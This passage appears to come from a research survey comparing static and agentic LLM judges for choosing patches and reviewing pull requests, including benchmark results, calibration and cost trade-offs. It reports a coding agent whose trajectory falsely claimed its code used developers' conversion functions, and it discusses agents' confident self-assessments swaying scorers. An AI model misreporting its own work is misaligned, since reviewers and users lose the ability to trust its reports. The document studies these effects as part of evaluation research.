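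In a programming contest, a valid input that makes a solution fail proves it wrong. When a test fails on a pull request, somebody must also check that the issue, the documentation or the existing behaviour supports the behaviour the test checks for. Hardly anyone would dispute that a crash or a broken existing feature is a bug.

### Choosing among several patches

Tests can help choose among several patches for the same issue even if they aren't very reliable, because they only have to rank a good patch above the bad ones.

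In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing among patches written by a coding agent. The agent solved 34.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt. When it wrote 26 patches for each issue, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the issues, which is the most any method of choosing could achieve.

In the first method, a separate agent trained to write tests explores the repository and writes scripts of ten tests each. The method discards any patch that does worse than the others on the project's existing tests, then ranks the rest by how many of the new tests they pass. In the second method, a trained model reads the issue, the coding agent's trajectory and the patch without running any code, then scores the patch by estimating the probability that it is correct.

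Each method levelled off as the number of patches grew, the first at 43.7% and the second at 42.8%. Combining them solved 51.0%. If e_k is the execution-free score of patch k and t_k is the number of new tests it passes, the combined score is

s_k = e_k + t_k if e_k is among the n highest scores, and −∞ otherwise

The check against existing tests comes after patches with low values of e_k have dropped out. Because e_k is always between 0 and 1 and t_k is a whole number, the tests decide the order of the remaining patches and e_k only breaks ties. Suppose n is 3 and four patches all pass the existing tests:

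| Patch | Execution-free score | New tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 9 | −∞ |

The tests alone would choose D and the execution-free score alone would choose A. The combination chooses B.

The two methods complement each other because they fail in different ways. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. Many passed even on the faulty code, and many others failed even on the correct solution, usually because of bugs in the tests. "Toxic" tests, which pass incorrect patches and fail correct ones, were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some issues. Removing patches with low execution-free scores first leaves fewer bad patches for toxic tests to promote.

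The execution-free model relied heavily on the trajectory. When Jain and colleagues trained it on patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They argue that the coding agent's confident remarks about its own work influence the model's verdicts, and they give an example of a wrong patch where this seems to have happened. But the trajectory also contains the output of any tests the coding agent ran, which is real evidence, so the model may have used both.

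More than half of the gain from combining the methods came from the project's existing tests. Adding only those tests to the execution-free score raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding the new tests raised it to 51.0%. Leaving out the top-n rule lowered the result to 49.8%, but with 500 issues a 1.2-point difference could easily be noise.

This may help explain why agent-written tests did worse than a static judge when Raghavendra and colleagues compared ways of choosing among 16 patches. Their test-based method ranked patches only by these tests, and if the agent failed to produce a test file, every patch for that issue scored zero.

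Even the combination achieved only about 55% of the improvement over a single attempt that perfect selection would have given. ARBITER achieved about 80% on LiveCodeBench, where it chose among 64 contest programs per problem. It raised the share of correct choices from 66.2% to 82.6%, and perfect selection would have reached 86.3%. The models and tasks differ, but the exact specifications of contest problems probably explain some of the difference between the two results.

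Coding agents have since improved, which leaves less to gain from choosing among their patches. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three stronger models each wrote one patch for the same 500 issues and solved 76.1% on average. Choosing a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%. The patches chosen by the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 78.2%, only about seven issues more than the best single model, which solved 76.8%.

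### Learned substitutes for running tests

The execution-free half of Jain and colleagues' method was fairly weak by later standards. When Zeng and colleagues tested it on newer patches, its AUC was 64.3, compared with 81.0 for their own method, Dockerless.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a much better scorer of the same type. It reads the whole trajectory and the patch without running any code, then outputs the probability that the patch resolves the issue. They used it to choose among 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified.

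| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-Coder-Flash's patches | Qwen3-Coder-Max's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Generated tests, Agentless | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| Generated tests, DeepSWE | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The two methods that ran generated tests hardly improved on a single attempt, while SWE-RM gained 8 to 10 points. SWE-RM still depends on running code, because it learned from trajectories that real tests had labelled, and the trajectories it reads include the results of whatever the coding agent ran. It also did better when it could read more of the trajectories. A version limited to 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) could score only 12.5% of them and reached 67.4% on the Max model's patches, compared with 74.4% for a version with eight times the capacity.

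A scorer can be good at picking the best of several patches but poor at judging a single one. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their scorer that improved the choice of patch by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. One was about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores matched the true chance of success more closely. When they used the scores as rewards to train coding agents, training went smoothly with the better-calibrated version and collapsed with the other. The finished scorer, SWE-RM, worked best alongside real tests. An agent trained on both solved 54.8% of the issues, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

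*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the test report itself. The model lists which tests would pass and fail, then gives a verdict. Making three predictions for each of eight patches per issue raised the coding agent's result on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same patches.

That comparison is uneven because the prompt for Sun and colleagues' model includes the benchmark's hidden tests and reference patch. The method therefore suits past issues, including those whose software no longer builds, but not new pull requests.

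Even with the answer in the prompt, the predictions matched real test runs only 75% to 77% of the time. This is well below the best result of Ugare and Chandra's exploring judges, though those used stronger models and different patches. The published precision and recall imply that the larger version of Sun and colleagues' model accepts about 27% of the patches that actually fail. About a quarter of the patches it predicts will fail would actually pass, so a predicted failure can't prove a fault the way a real test failure can.

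## Do reviewers with tools find what human reviewers find in real pull requests?

Most of the judges described so far had to decide whether a patch fixes a known issue. Reviewing an everyday pull request is more open-ended, because the reviewer comments on whatever looks wrong, and sometimes nothing is wrong. Researchers can score such a reviewer by asking people to rate its comments, checking whether it raises the same problems as human reviewers, or comparing its verdicts with maintainers' merge decisions.

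### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

OpenAI evaluated the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, mainly by having people rate its comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compares the ratings of three versions on recent commits to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 with only the diff made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also explore the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for review, did better still, and fewer of its comments were wrong or unimportant.

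The gain from tools is fairly convincing because the model stayed the same. Trębacz (2025), in a talk with the same title, credits repository-wide context, but the experiment added repository access and execution together, so either could explain the gain. The ratings covered only the comments each version wrote, so they don't measure how many problems all three missed. OpenAI was also assessing its own product.

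OpenAI wanted a few reliable comments more than a long list of doubtful ones, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues define the expected value of a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false

Here C_saved is what a correct comment saves, C_check is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false is the damage from a false alarm. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, posting it is worthwhile when

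p > (C_check + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would waste two hours later, the comment is worth posting when the probability that it is correct is above 15/130, or about 12%. If the problem would waste only 10 minutes, the threshold is 15/20, or 75%. If it would waste 2 minutes, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should not post the comment even if it is certainly correct. The researchers' example of a problem this minor is a spelling mistake in a comment in someone's private research notebook.

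Developers can also instruct the reviewer to report only the problems that are most critical and certain, or to report as many as possible. The share of problems it finds therefore depends partly on its instructions, which makes products harder to compare.

In everyday use, authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to code changes. These rates suggest that many comments are worth reading, but an author may follow a mistaken comment, especially if Codex makes the change, or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. They take this as a sign that it isn't more lenient toward code from the same underlying model, though they acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests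 differ. They also report that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes, but give no figure.

Another experiment varied how much computation the reviewer could use. GPT-5.1-Codex reviewed changes with problems that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the coding agent had used, it found a large share of the severe problems, and a bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms. It consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code, where its performance also fell faster as the budget shrank. The researchers note that the test cannot show whether any new findings are correct. It also leaves out whatever the earlier model missed, including problems that only a person would notice.

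### Human comments turned into tests

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often automated reviewers raise the problems that people raised. The researchers started with 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests. A model discarded comments that named no concrete, checkable problem. For each remaining comment, it tried to write a test that fails on the submitted code and passes on the code after the pull request's author addressed the comment. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then revised the submitted code using the human comment but without seeing the test. The researchers kept a comment only if this revision passed the test. The resulting benchmark, c-CRAB, contains 234 comments from 184 pull requests.

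The benchmark scores an automated reviewer by having Claude Code revise each pull request using that reviewer's comments, then running the tests. In one case, a human reviewer of python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots, noticed that a function for rejecting malformed keyboards would crash on the input [1]. Codex described the same fault in quite different words, so a measure based on shared wording would have given it almost no credit, but the revised code passed the test.

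| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests passed | Of the 42 tests that run the code | Of the 192 tests that inspect the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% | 16.1% |

Together the four passed 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%). Zhang and colleagues contrast this with 100% for the human reviewers, but the benchmark guarantees that score by including only human comments that led to a passing revision. A second human reviewer would probably not have raised all the same points either.

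Despite its name, PR-Agent is the only one of the four that works like a static judge. According to its documentation, each review uses a single call to a language model. The prompt contains the diff with at least three unchanged lines on either side of each edit. The software also searches a few lines further back for the start of the enclosing function or class, according to *Dynamic context* by Qodo, the company that developed PR-Agent and later donated it to its users. If a pull request is too long for one prompt, the software leaves out blocks that only delete code, according to Qodo's *Compression strategy*. The model cannot open any other file. PR-Agent only just reaches level 2 of the five levels of access.

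The other three are commercial agents that can work with a whole repository. Claude Code beat PR-Agent by 9 points and Devin beat it by less than 2, while Codex scored 3 points below it. With 234 tests, the 95% interval for each pass rate extends 5 or 6 points either way, so the order of Devin, PR-Agent and Codex could be due to chance.

Even Claude Code's lead is weak evidence about the effect of tools, because these products differ in much more than their access to the repository. They have different prompts and probably different models, and Zhang and colleagues do not report which model PR-Agent used or whether the other reviewers ran any code. Claude Code also made more than twice as many comments as PR-Agent, so it had more chances to raise the human reviewer's point. Per 100 comments, Codex passed 14.5 tests, PR-Agent 10.3, Claude Code 5.6 and Devin 4.3. Since OpenAI designed its reviewer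 to comment sparingly, Codex's last place may reflect that choice more than its ability to find problems.

Another difficulty is that about 82% of the tests inspect the text or interface of the source code instead of running it, so they can reject a sound fix that looks different from the expected one. In PostHog, a product analytics program, a pull request limited certain names to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type with no fixed limit. Claude Code noticed that the limit was too short, but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The revision failed because the test searches the source for the human reviewer's field type. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a strength of the benchmark, since the human's solution was better, but Claude Code's comment would still have told a reader about the problem.

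Claude Code's lead over PR-Agent comes entirely from these source-inspecting tests. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 16 and Devin passed 13. These results provide no evidence that the agents were better than PR-Agent at finding faults in behaviour, though 42 tests are too few to rule out a difference.

The coding agent that makes the revisions may also affect the scores. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tests it would pass without any review, so it may have fixed some of the problems without help from the comments. Claude Code also revised the code in response to its own comments, which it may follow more easily than those of other reviewers.

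Despite the low pass rates, two annotators considered 77 of the 92 comments they examined useful (84%). The comments came from the four reviewers on six pull requests, and the useful share ranged from 78% to 94% between reviewers. The annotators counted any valid problem or suggested improvement, however small, and six pull requests is a small sample. Still, the reviewers seem to have missed the issues that humans raised mainly because they commented on other things.

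Compared with people, the automated reviewers wrote more about unusual inputs and missing tests, and less about design, documentation and maintainability. They were also better at finding the human reviewers' points about correctness and unusual inputs than those about maintainability, where they passed only 8% to 27% of the tests. One human reviewer of PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning library, asked an author to detect a particular environment the same way the existing code did. A reviewer would have to search the repository to make that comment. Agents can do this, but apparently they don't often look for a project's conventions. The exploring agents in *AACR-Bench* had a similar weakness.

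### One pass, several passes and tools

A fairer test of tools gives the same model the same pull requests with and without them. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 pull requests from the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench. Human reviewers had asked for at least one substantial change in exactly half of them. From the other half, the researchers removed cases where a later commit seemed to fix a bug the reviewers had missed. A language model checks whether each automated review mentions the requested changes, and any other finding counts as a false alarm.

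The table gives precision, recall and F1 on a 100-point scale for the two models that the researchers tested in all four set-ups. They refer to PR-Agent as PR-Review.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro: precision, recall, F1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with a simple prompt | 8.0, 21.3, 11.7 | 9.9, 14.3, 11.7 |
| Agent that can explore the repository | 9.9, 19.1, 13.1 | 8.3, 22.7, 12.2 |
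| Two agents that debate their findings | 7.0, 17.6, 10.0 | 6.3, 17.2, 9.2 |
| One call with PR-Agent's prompt | 16.7, 23.2, 19.4 | 14.9, 23.5, 18.2 |

Exploring the repository raised F1 by 1.4 points for Gemini and 0.5 for Claude. Gemini became more precise but found slightly fewer of the requested changes, while Claude found many more but was less precise. On changes to what the code does, as opposed to how it is organised or documented, Claude's F1 rose from 19.3 to 22.7 and Gemini's fell from 24.5 to 21.3. (The paper's overall averages, 12.5 without tools and 12.6 with them, make the difference look even smaller. But the average without tools includes a third model, DeepSeek-R1, which could not use tools.)

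A better prompt helped much more. In a single call, PR-Agent's prompt scored 7.7 points higher than the simple prompt for Gemini and 6.6 points higher for Claude. Zeng and colleagues did not combine that prompt with tools, so their results do not show whether the two gains would add up. Both models date from early 2025, and newer models may make better use of a repository.

The researchers examined 100 of PR-Agent's false alarms about functional problems and attributed 48 of them to a poor understanding of the surrounding code. Their example suggests that tools may not be what is needed to prevent these. In Astropy, an astronomy library, PR-Agent warned that a variable might be of a type that would cause a crash, although the same commit had just created it with the right type, so the evidence was probably already in the prompt. Repository search seems more likely to help with another 13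 false alarms, which arose because the model lacked information about a project's conventions. In SymPy, an algebra library, PR-Agent flagged an expression that is standard throughout the project.

Reviews also varied a lot between runs. In five runs, the same model found only 27 of the requested changes every time. Zeng and colleagues therefore ran PR-Agent several times on each pull request and asked a model to merge the reviews into one. Merging ten reviews raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 from 15.3 to 21.9 and the share of requested changes it found from 14% to 30%. Merging five reviews raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 19.4 to 23.8.

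These gains are larger than those from exploring the repository, and the reviewer achieved them without tools. An agent also gets several chances to think about a change as it works, so if it outperforms a single call, some of the improvement may come from those extra chances rather than from its tools. Comparing an agent with several combined static reviews would be more informative, especially if both used about the same amount of computation.

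*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that a second look helps. It starts from bugs in SWE-bench and traces each one back to the pull request that introduced it. The automated reviewer sees that pull request and has to notice the bug. Any review the project did at the time had not prevented the bug, so this benchmark mostly tests for bugs that human reviewers missed, whereas c-CRAB tests for problems they found.

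Pereira and colleagues compared a single model call with Reflexion, in which the model criticises its own review and looks for bugs it missed. Neither method uses tools or runs code, and the prompts contain only the diff and the pull request's title and description. The table gives the results of the expanded study, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), on 174 pull requests. Each figure is an average over three LLM judges, which decided whether a comment identified the bug, made another useful point or was noise.

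| Reviewer | Known bugs found, one call | Known bugs found, Reflexion | Useful comments, one call | Useful comments, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |

Every model found more of the bugs with Reflexion, although GPT-5.2's gain was not statistically significant. GPT-5 mini gained enough to match GPT-5.2. The benchmark also includes Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, which found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. Google does not disclose the reviewer's model or harness, so this result doesn't show whether tools help.

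The effect on usefulness is less certain. In the original study, Reflexion lowered GPT-5.2's share of useful comments from 84% to 66% and GPT-5 mini's from 74% to 48%, and Pereira and colleagues concluded that finding more bugs also produces more noise. In the expanded study, Reflexion raised the share of useful comments. The additional judges cannot explain this reversal, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only judge in the original study, also rated Reflexion's comments as more useful in the expanded one. Either the reviews or the instructions to the judges must have changed.

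Usefulness is also very hard to measure. One judge considered 37% of GPT-5 mini's comments useful, while another considered 96% of the same comments useful. Three experienced developers labelled a sample of 60 comments, and each pair of them agreed on only 48% to 75%. The 84% in c-CRAB is therefore best treated as rough too. The judges agreed much more closely on which reviewer found more of the known bugs, because they could compare each comment with a description of the bug.

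*CR-Bench* may also understate the value of tools if anyone uses it to test them. Pereira and colleagues used a language model to discard bugs that a careful reviewer could not have detected from the change, and they explain that this removes cases that depend on outside context. Exploring the repository would matter most in those cases.

### Decisions to merge

No published study appears to have tested the same model with and without tools against maintainers' decisions to merge or reject ordinary software changes. The closest is *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which covers Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language in which the computer checks every proof. *MathlibPR* collects 11,409 versions of pull requests that Mathlib's maintainers accepted and 4,486 that they did not accept as they stood. All had passed the project's build checks, so a judge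 could not reject any of them simply for failing to compile.

Four open models judged these versions from a prompt alone. Two agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also read the repository, but not its history. They judged a sample of 500 versions of each kind. When given the most information, Codex recognised 92% of the accepted versions but 12% of the others. If it accepted the remaining 88%, its J was 0.04. Claude Code returned a usable answer in 56% of cases.

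The models without tools were even worse at recognising versions that were not ready. DeepSeek's model recognised 2.3% of them and Qwen's none. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the agents', because the models and the samples differ. These open models were also much weaker than those behind the agents. Adding automated diagnostics and the pull request's description to the prompt did not make DeepSeek's model more critical. The share of accepted versions it recognised rose from 33% to about 70%, but the share of versions that were not ready that it recognised fell slightly, from 3.5%.

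Running the code would probably not have helped much here, since Lean had already checked the proofs. Maintainers mostly had to decide whether a contribution was general enough, well organised and consistent with the rest of the library. The labels are also harsh, because at least 3,687 of the 4,486 unaccepted versions (82%) belong to pull requests that Mathlib later merged after revisions, some of which may have been minor. A judge that accepted such a version may have disagreed with the maintainers only on small points.

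Decisions to merge are an even noisier standard in ordinary projects. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 pull requests by coding agents. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were related to the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason. If merge decisions were the standard, a judge that correctly approved the code in all the other cases would be marked wrong on almost two thirds of the rejected pull requests.

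Acceptance is not a reliable sign of good code either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's connections with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that merging was a poor indicator of the code's later quality. The maintainers in METR's study also rejected many human patches that their projects had already merged.

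A judge may also predict these decisions for the wrong reasons. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that predicts acceptance from information such as the description's clarity, submission time and diff size, without an LLM judging the code. An agent that can look up an author's record might agree with maintainers more often without finding faults any better. A comparison of judges with and without tools would be more informative if it hid the author's identity and used only rejections that maintainers had explained with a reason about the code.

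## What do verdicts cost, and when is the extra cost worth paying?

A static judge costs little more than one model call. An agentic judge uses more tokens, keeps the change's author waiting longer, and may need a working environment that somebody has to build. Developers have to check what either judge reports. Most studies report tokens and waiting time, which are easy to measure, but leave out the work of building the environment and checking the reports, which can cost far more.

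### Tokens and waiting time

In DevAI, tools made the judge eleven times slower but only 3% more expensive. The gap in cost is usually wider. In Ugare and Chandra's work, exploration replaced a single call with about 20 steps, and their template doubled that number. The model receives the history of the run again at each step. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which made up 82% to 93% of the input in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, but every step still adds to the cost.

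*Agentic Code Review in the Terminal* (Charoenwet, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) analysed the trajectories of review agents that work from a command line. The agents' comments were more precise, but exploring the repository and validating findings added a lot of overhead. Successful reviews involved better planning and less validation later on. Agents may validate more when a change is hard to judge, though, so the extra validation isn't necessarily wasted.

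*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed prices. Its benchmark has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request introduced a bug that people later confirmed, half during review and half after the merge. The reviewers could read the repository and run code, but did not know there was a bug to find. The table averages the two halves.

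| Reviewer | Known bugs among its top five comments | Model charges per review | Minutes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 44% | $0.13 | 5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | $0.62 | 4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | $1.77 | 4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt asking for more findings | 63% | $1.59 | 7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, five reviews merged into one | 62% | $9.77 | 25 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | $2.97 | 10 | 6.3 |

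More expensive reviews were not reliably better. Sol cost almost three times as much as Luna and found about as many bugs. Merging five of Sol's reviews helped, as Zeng and colleagues also found, but a different prompt helped just as much at a sixth of the price. The same prompt change made no difference for Opus 5. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of bugs it found from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

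Most of this money goes to reading. Across the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested, reading and searching took up 75% of the steps and running code only 8%. The agents opened the file with the bug in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%, so more searching would often not have helped. The harness can also change the cost unexpectedly. In Claude Code, Opus 5 started an average of nine sub-agents per review, which sharply increased its cost, while in GitHub's Copilot harness it started none.

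*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* examines which pull requests take more tokens to review. Four agents reviewed each of 465 pull requests written by coding agents, looking for problems with security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth fixed what they found. The researchers repeated this with three models. They scored the changed files with CodeHealth, a commercial measure of maintainability from 1 to 10. For pull requests of the same size, each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. A typical pull request in the healthiest group therefore used 22% to 35% fewer tokens than one in the least healthy group.

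Size affected token use more than CodeHealth did. The published coefficients imply that doubling the number of changed lines raised token use by 25% to 51%, depending on the model. Adjusting for the length of the changed files largely removed the effect of CodeHealth. The median file was 2,146 lines long in the least healthy group and 128 in the healthiest, so unhealthy code seems to use more tokens mainly because there is more of it to read. The reviewers did not write more comments on unhealthy code. The study did not check whether any comments were correct, so it is unclear whether the extra tokens improved the reviews.

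Some runs use far more tokens than the typical one. With Qwen3.6, 103 of the 465 pull requests had at least one review agent that got stuck and had to be stopped, and median token use on these was 2.6 times that of the others. Before the researchers limited how much text the tools could return, a single tool result contained 11.3 million characters. A team that budgets from median costs will therefore probably spend more than it expects.

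### Paying for the author's trajectory

When a coding agent wrote the change, a reviewer can also read its trajectory. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* measures what this adds. Three coding agents each attempted 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the results in two harnesses. A model also compared each result with a reference solution and wrote down the problems. This produced 882 reference comments, 51 of which explained why the code failed its task's official tests. The paper counts how many of the 882 problems GPT-5.6 Sol also raised.

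In the study, the "diff-only" reviewer lacked the trajectory but could still explore the repository, so it was an agentic judge. The costs and times below are averages of the medians for the six combinations of coding agent and harness.

| What the reviewer had besides the diff and repository | Reference comments found | Test-failure comments found | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.45 | 2.1 |
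| The user's and agent's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.52 | 2.3 |
| The trajectory, with the reviewer first selecting useful evidence | 27.8% | 31.7% | $0.72 | 2.7 |
| The trajectory, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.1% | 32.5% | $0.86 | 3.2 |
| The trajectory, first turned into a list of questions with evidence | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.58 | 4.8 |

With 2.6 reference comments per implementation, the messages cost only about 50 cents for each extra comment found. Replacing them with the list of questions cost about $30 for each further comment, but many of those comments explained test failures, which may justify the price. There were only 51 such comments, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

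In one case, the coding agent added a new way of converting data and wrote that it would still use developers' own conversion functions. The reviewer tested this claim with a function that always returns 999. The new code returned 1, so it was not using the function.

Reviewers given the full trajectory without instructions on how to use it found only 25.9% of the comments, and on code by GPT-5.6 Sol they did worse than reviewers given no trajectory. They opened only about a tenth of the trajectory's text. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly found that full trajectories raised a reviewing agent's cost by 29% to 43% on two benchmarks without consistently improving results.

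Some of the benefit may come from the user's original request rather than the trajectory. Reviewers given the trajectory, or only the messages, also saw that request, while the diff-only reviewer received no description of the task. Supplying the request might have been a much cheaper fix. The researchers did not measure precision, but reviewers wrote about as many comments with the messages or the list of questions as without them, so they did not find more problems simply by commenting more.

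### Environments and people's time

None of these dollar figures includes the cost of building an environment. Yang and colleagues prepared a container for each pull request and dropped those that failed to build, which a company can't do with its own repository. If preparing and maintaining an environment costs F and the judge uses it for N changes, it adds F/N to the cost of each verdict. F/N is small for a busy project but can be most of the cost for a script that changes four times.

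Developers' time can cost more than the model. Suppose a developer costs $100 an hour (an invented figure) and takes five minutes to check a comment. Checking Opus 5's six comments then costs about $50, compared with $3 for producing them. Many comments will be useless. Lin and colleagues, whom *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* cites, found that developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer. Some of the rejected comments were redundant or outside the scope of the change rather than wrong, but somebody still had to read them.

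Extra computation can be worthwhile if it removes false alarms. In OpenAI's budget study, letting the reviewer use more tokens mainly did that.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth its cost. It says developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, while reviews by agents are instantaneous and deterministic. But the agents Yang and colleagues studied took 2 to 29 minutes, and Zeng and colleagues found that repeated reviews of the same pull requests varied a lot. Agents may still be much faster than waiting for a colleague, but the comparison has to include the time agents take and the time people spend on their comments.

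### A break-even rule

Let c_s and c_a be the full cost of a static and an agentic verdict, including people's time and the environment. Let e_s and e_a be the shares of changes that each judge gets wrong, and L the cost of an error. The expected costs per change are c_s + e_s·L and c_a + e_a·L, so the agentic judge is worth using when

c_a − c_s < (e_s − e_a)·L

In this example with invented numbers, one change in five is bad. The static judge accepts half of the bad changes (10% of all changes), and the agentic judge accepts a fifth of them (4% of all changes). Both judges reject the same small share of good changes.

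| Invented figures, per change | Throwaway script | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model charges | $2 | $2 |
| Extra time spent waiting and checking | $1 | $5 |
| Environment | $40 / 4 changes = $10 | $3,000 / 1,000 changes = $3 |
| Total extra cost | $13 | $10 |
| Cost of a wrong acceptance | $20 | $5,000 |
| Expected saving from fewer errors | 0.06 × $20 = $1.20 | 0.06 × $5,000 = $300 |
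| Better choice | Static judge | Agentic judge |

For the payment system, the agentic judge would still break even if it prevented only one wrong acceptance in 500 changes. But with exploration alone, Opus 4.5 made one more error than it did when given the modified files, so exploration was not worth any extra cost in that comparison, no matter how expensive an error might be.

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections usually have different costs. If a share b of changes are bad, and a judge accepts a share f of the bad ones and rejects a share r of the good ones, the expected cost of its errors is

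b·f·L_accept + (1 − b)·r·L_reject

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows why the second term matters. A coding agent solved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. The rate fell to 25.1% when an execution-free judge had to approve each patch first, because the judge rejected 23% of the correct patches and there were no other attempts to use instead.

The benchmark scores a wrong patch the same as no patch, so a filter on single patches can only lower the score, but a company might still want one. If the filter also stopped half of the wrong patches (an invented figure), it would block about 34 wrong patches and 7 correct ones in every 100. That would be worthwhile if merging a wrong patch does more than about a fifth as much harm as losing a correct one.

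The rule also needs a realistic estimate of how common bad changes are. In Yang and colleagues' study, Opus 5 cost $2.35 more per review than Luna and raised the share of bugs found by 16 percentage points, which works out to about $15 per extra bug. But every pull request in the benchmark had a known bug. If only one in 20 did, each extra bug found would cost nearly $300, not counting the time to read twice as many comments.

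More verification does not always reduce errors either. Iyengar used public data in which eight LLM judges had assessed answers to mathematics questions. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A majority vote makes accepted answers less likely to be right when it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than the rate for correct ones. Here the factors were 1.05 and 1.03. On difficult science questions, nine calls helped by up to 4.8 points. On both sets, however, always using nine calls was worse than the best split of the same budget between writing answers and checking them.

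Even when an extra check helps, the next one may help less. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, one round of independent review reached 62.7% accuracy on command-line tasks and used 38,200 tokens. A second round doubled token use and raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

A cascade tries to avoid paying for tools on every change. The static judge decides the cases it is sure about and passes the rest, a share q, to the agentic judge. The average cost per change is

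c = c_static + q × c_agentic

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) credits FrugalGPT, an earlier system for choosing among commercial models, with popularizing cascades. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a cascade for judging, though not specifically for judging code. Its first judge, JEV, returns a verdict with a probability and no explanation, and a stronger model decides the cases where the probability is too low. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the cascade passed on 34% of cases and kept 99% of the stronger judge's accuracy at 57% of its price. If the cases passed on were of average length, the stronger judge accounted for 34 of those 57 percentage points, so JEV must have cost about 23% as much as the stronger judge would have for all the cases.

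Those savings depend on the first judge giving low confidence when it is wrong. JEV's probability often reflected its accuracy but did not reliably flag wrong answers that were elaborately written. A plausible patch with a hidden fault may cause the same problem.

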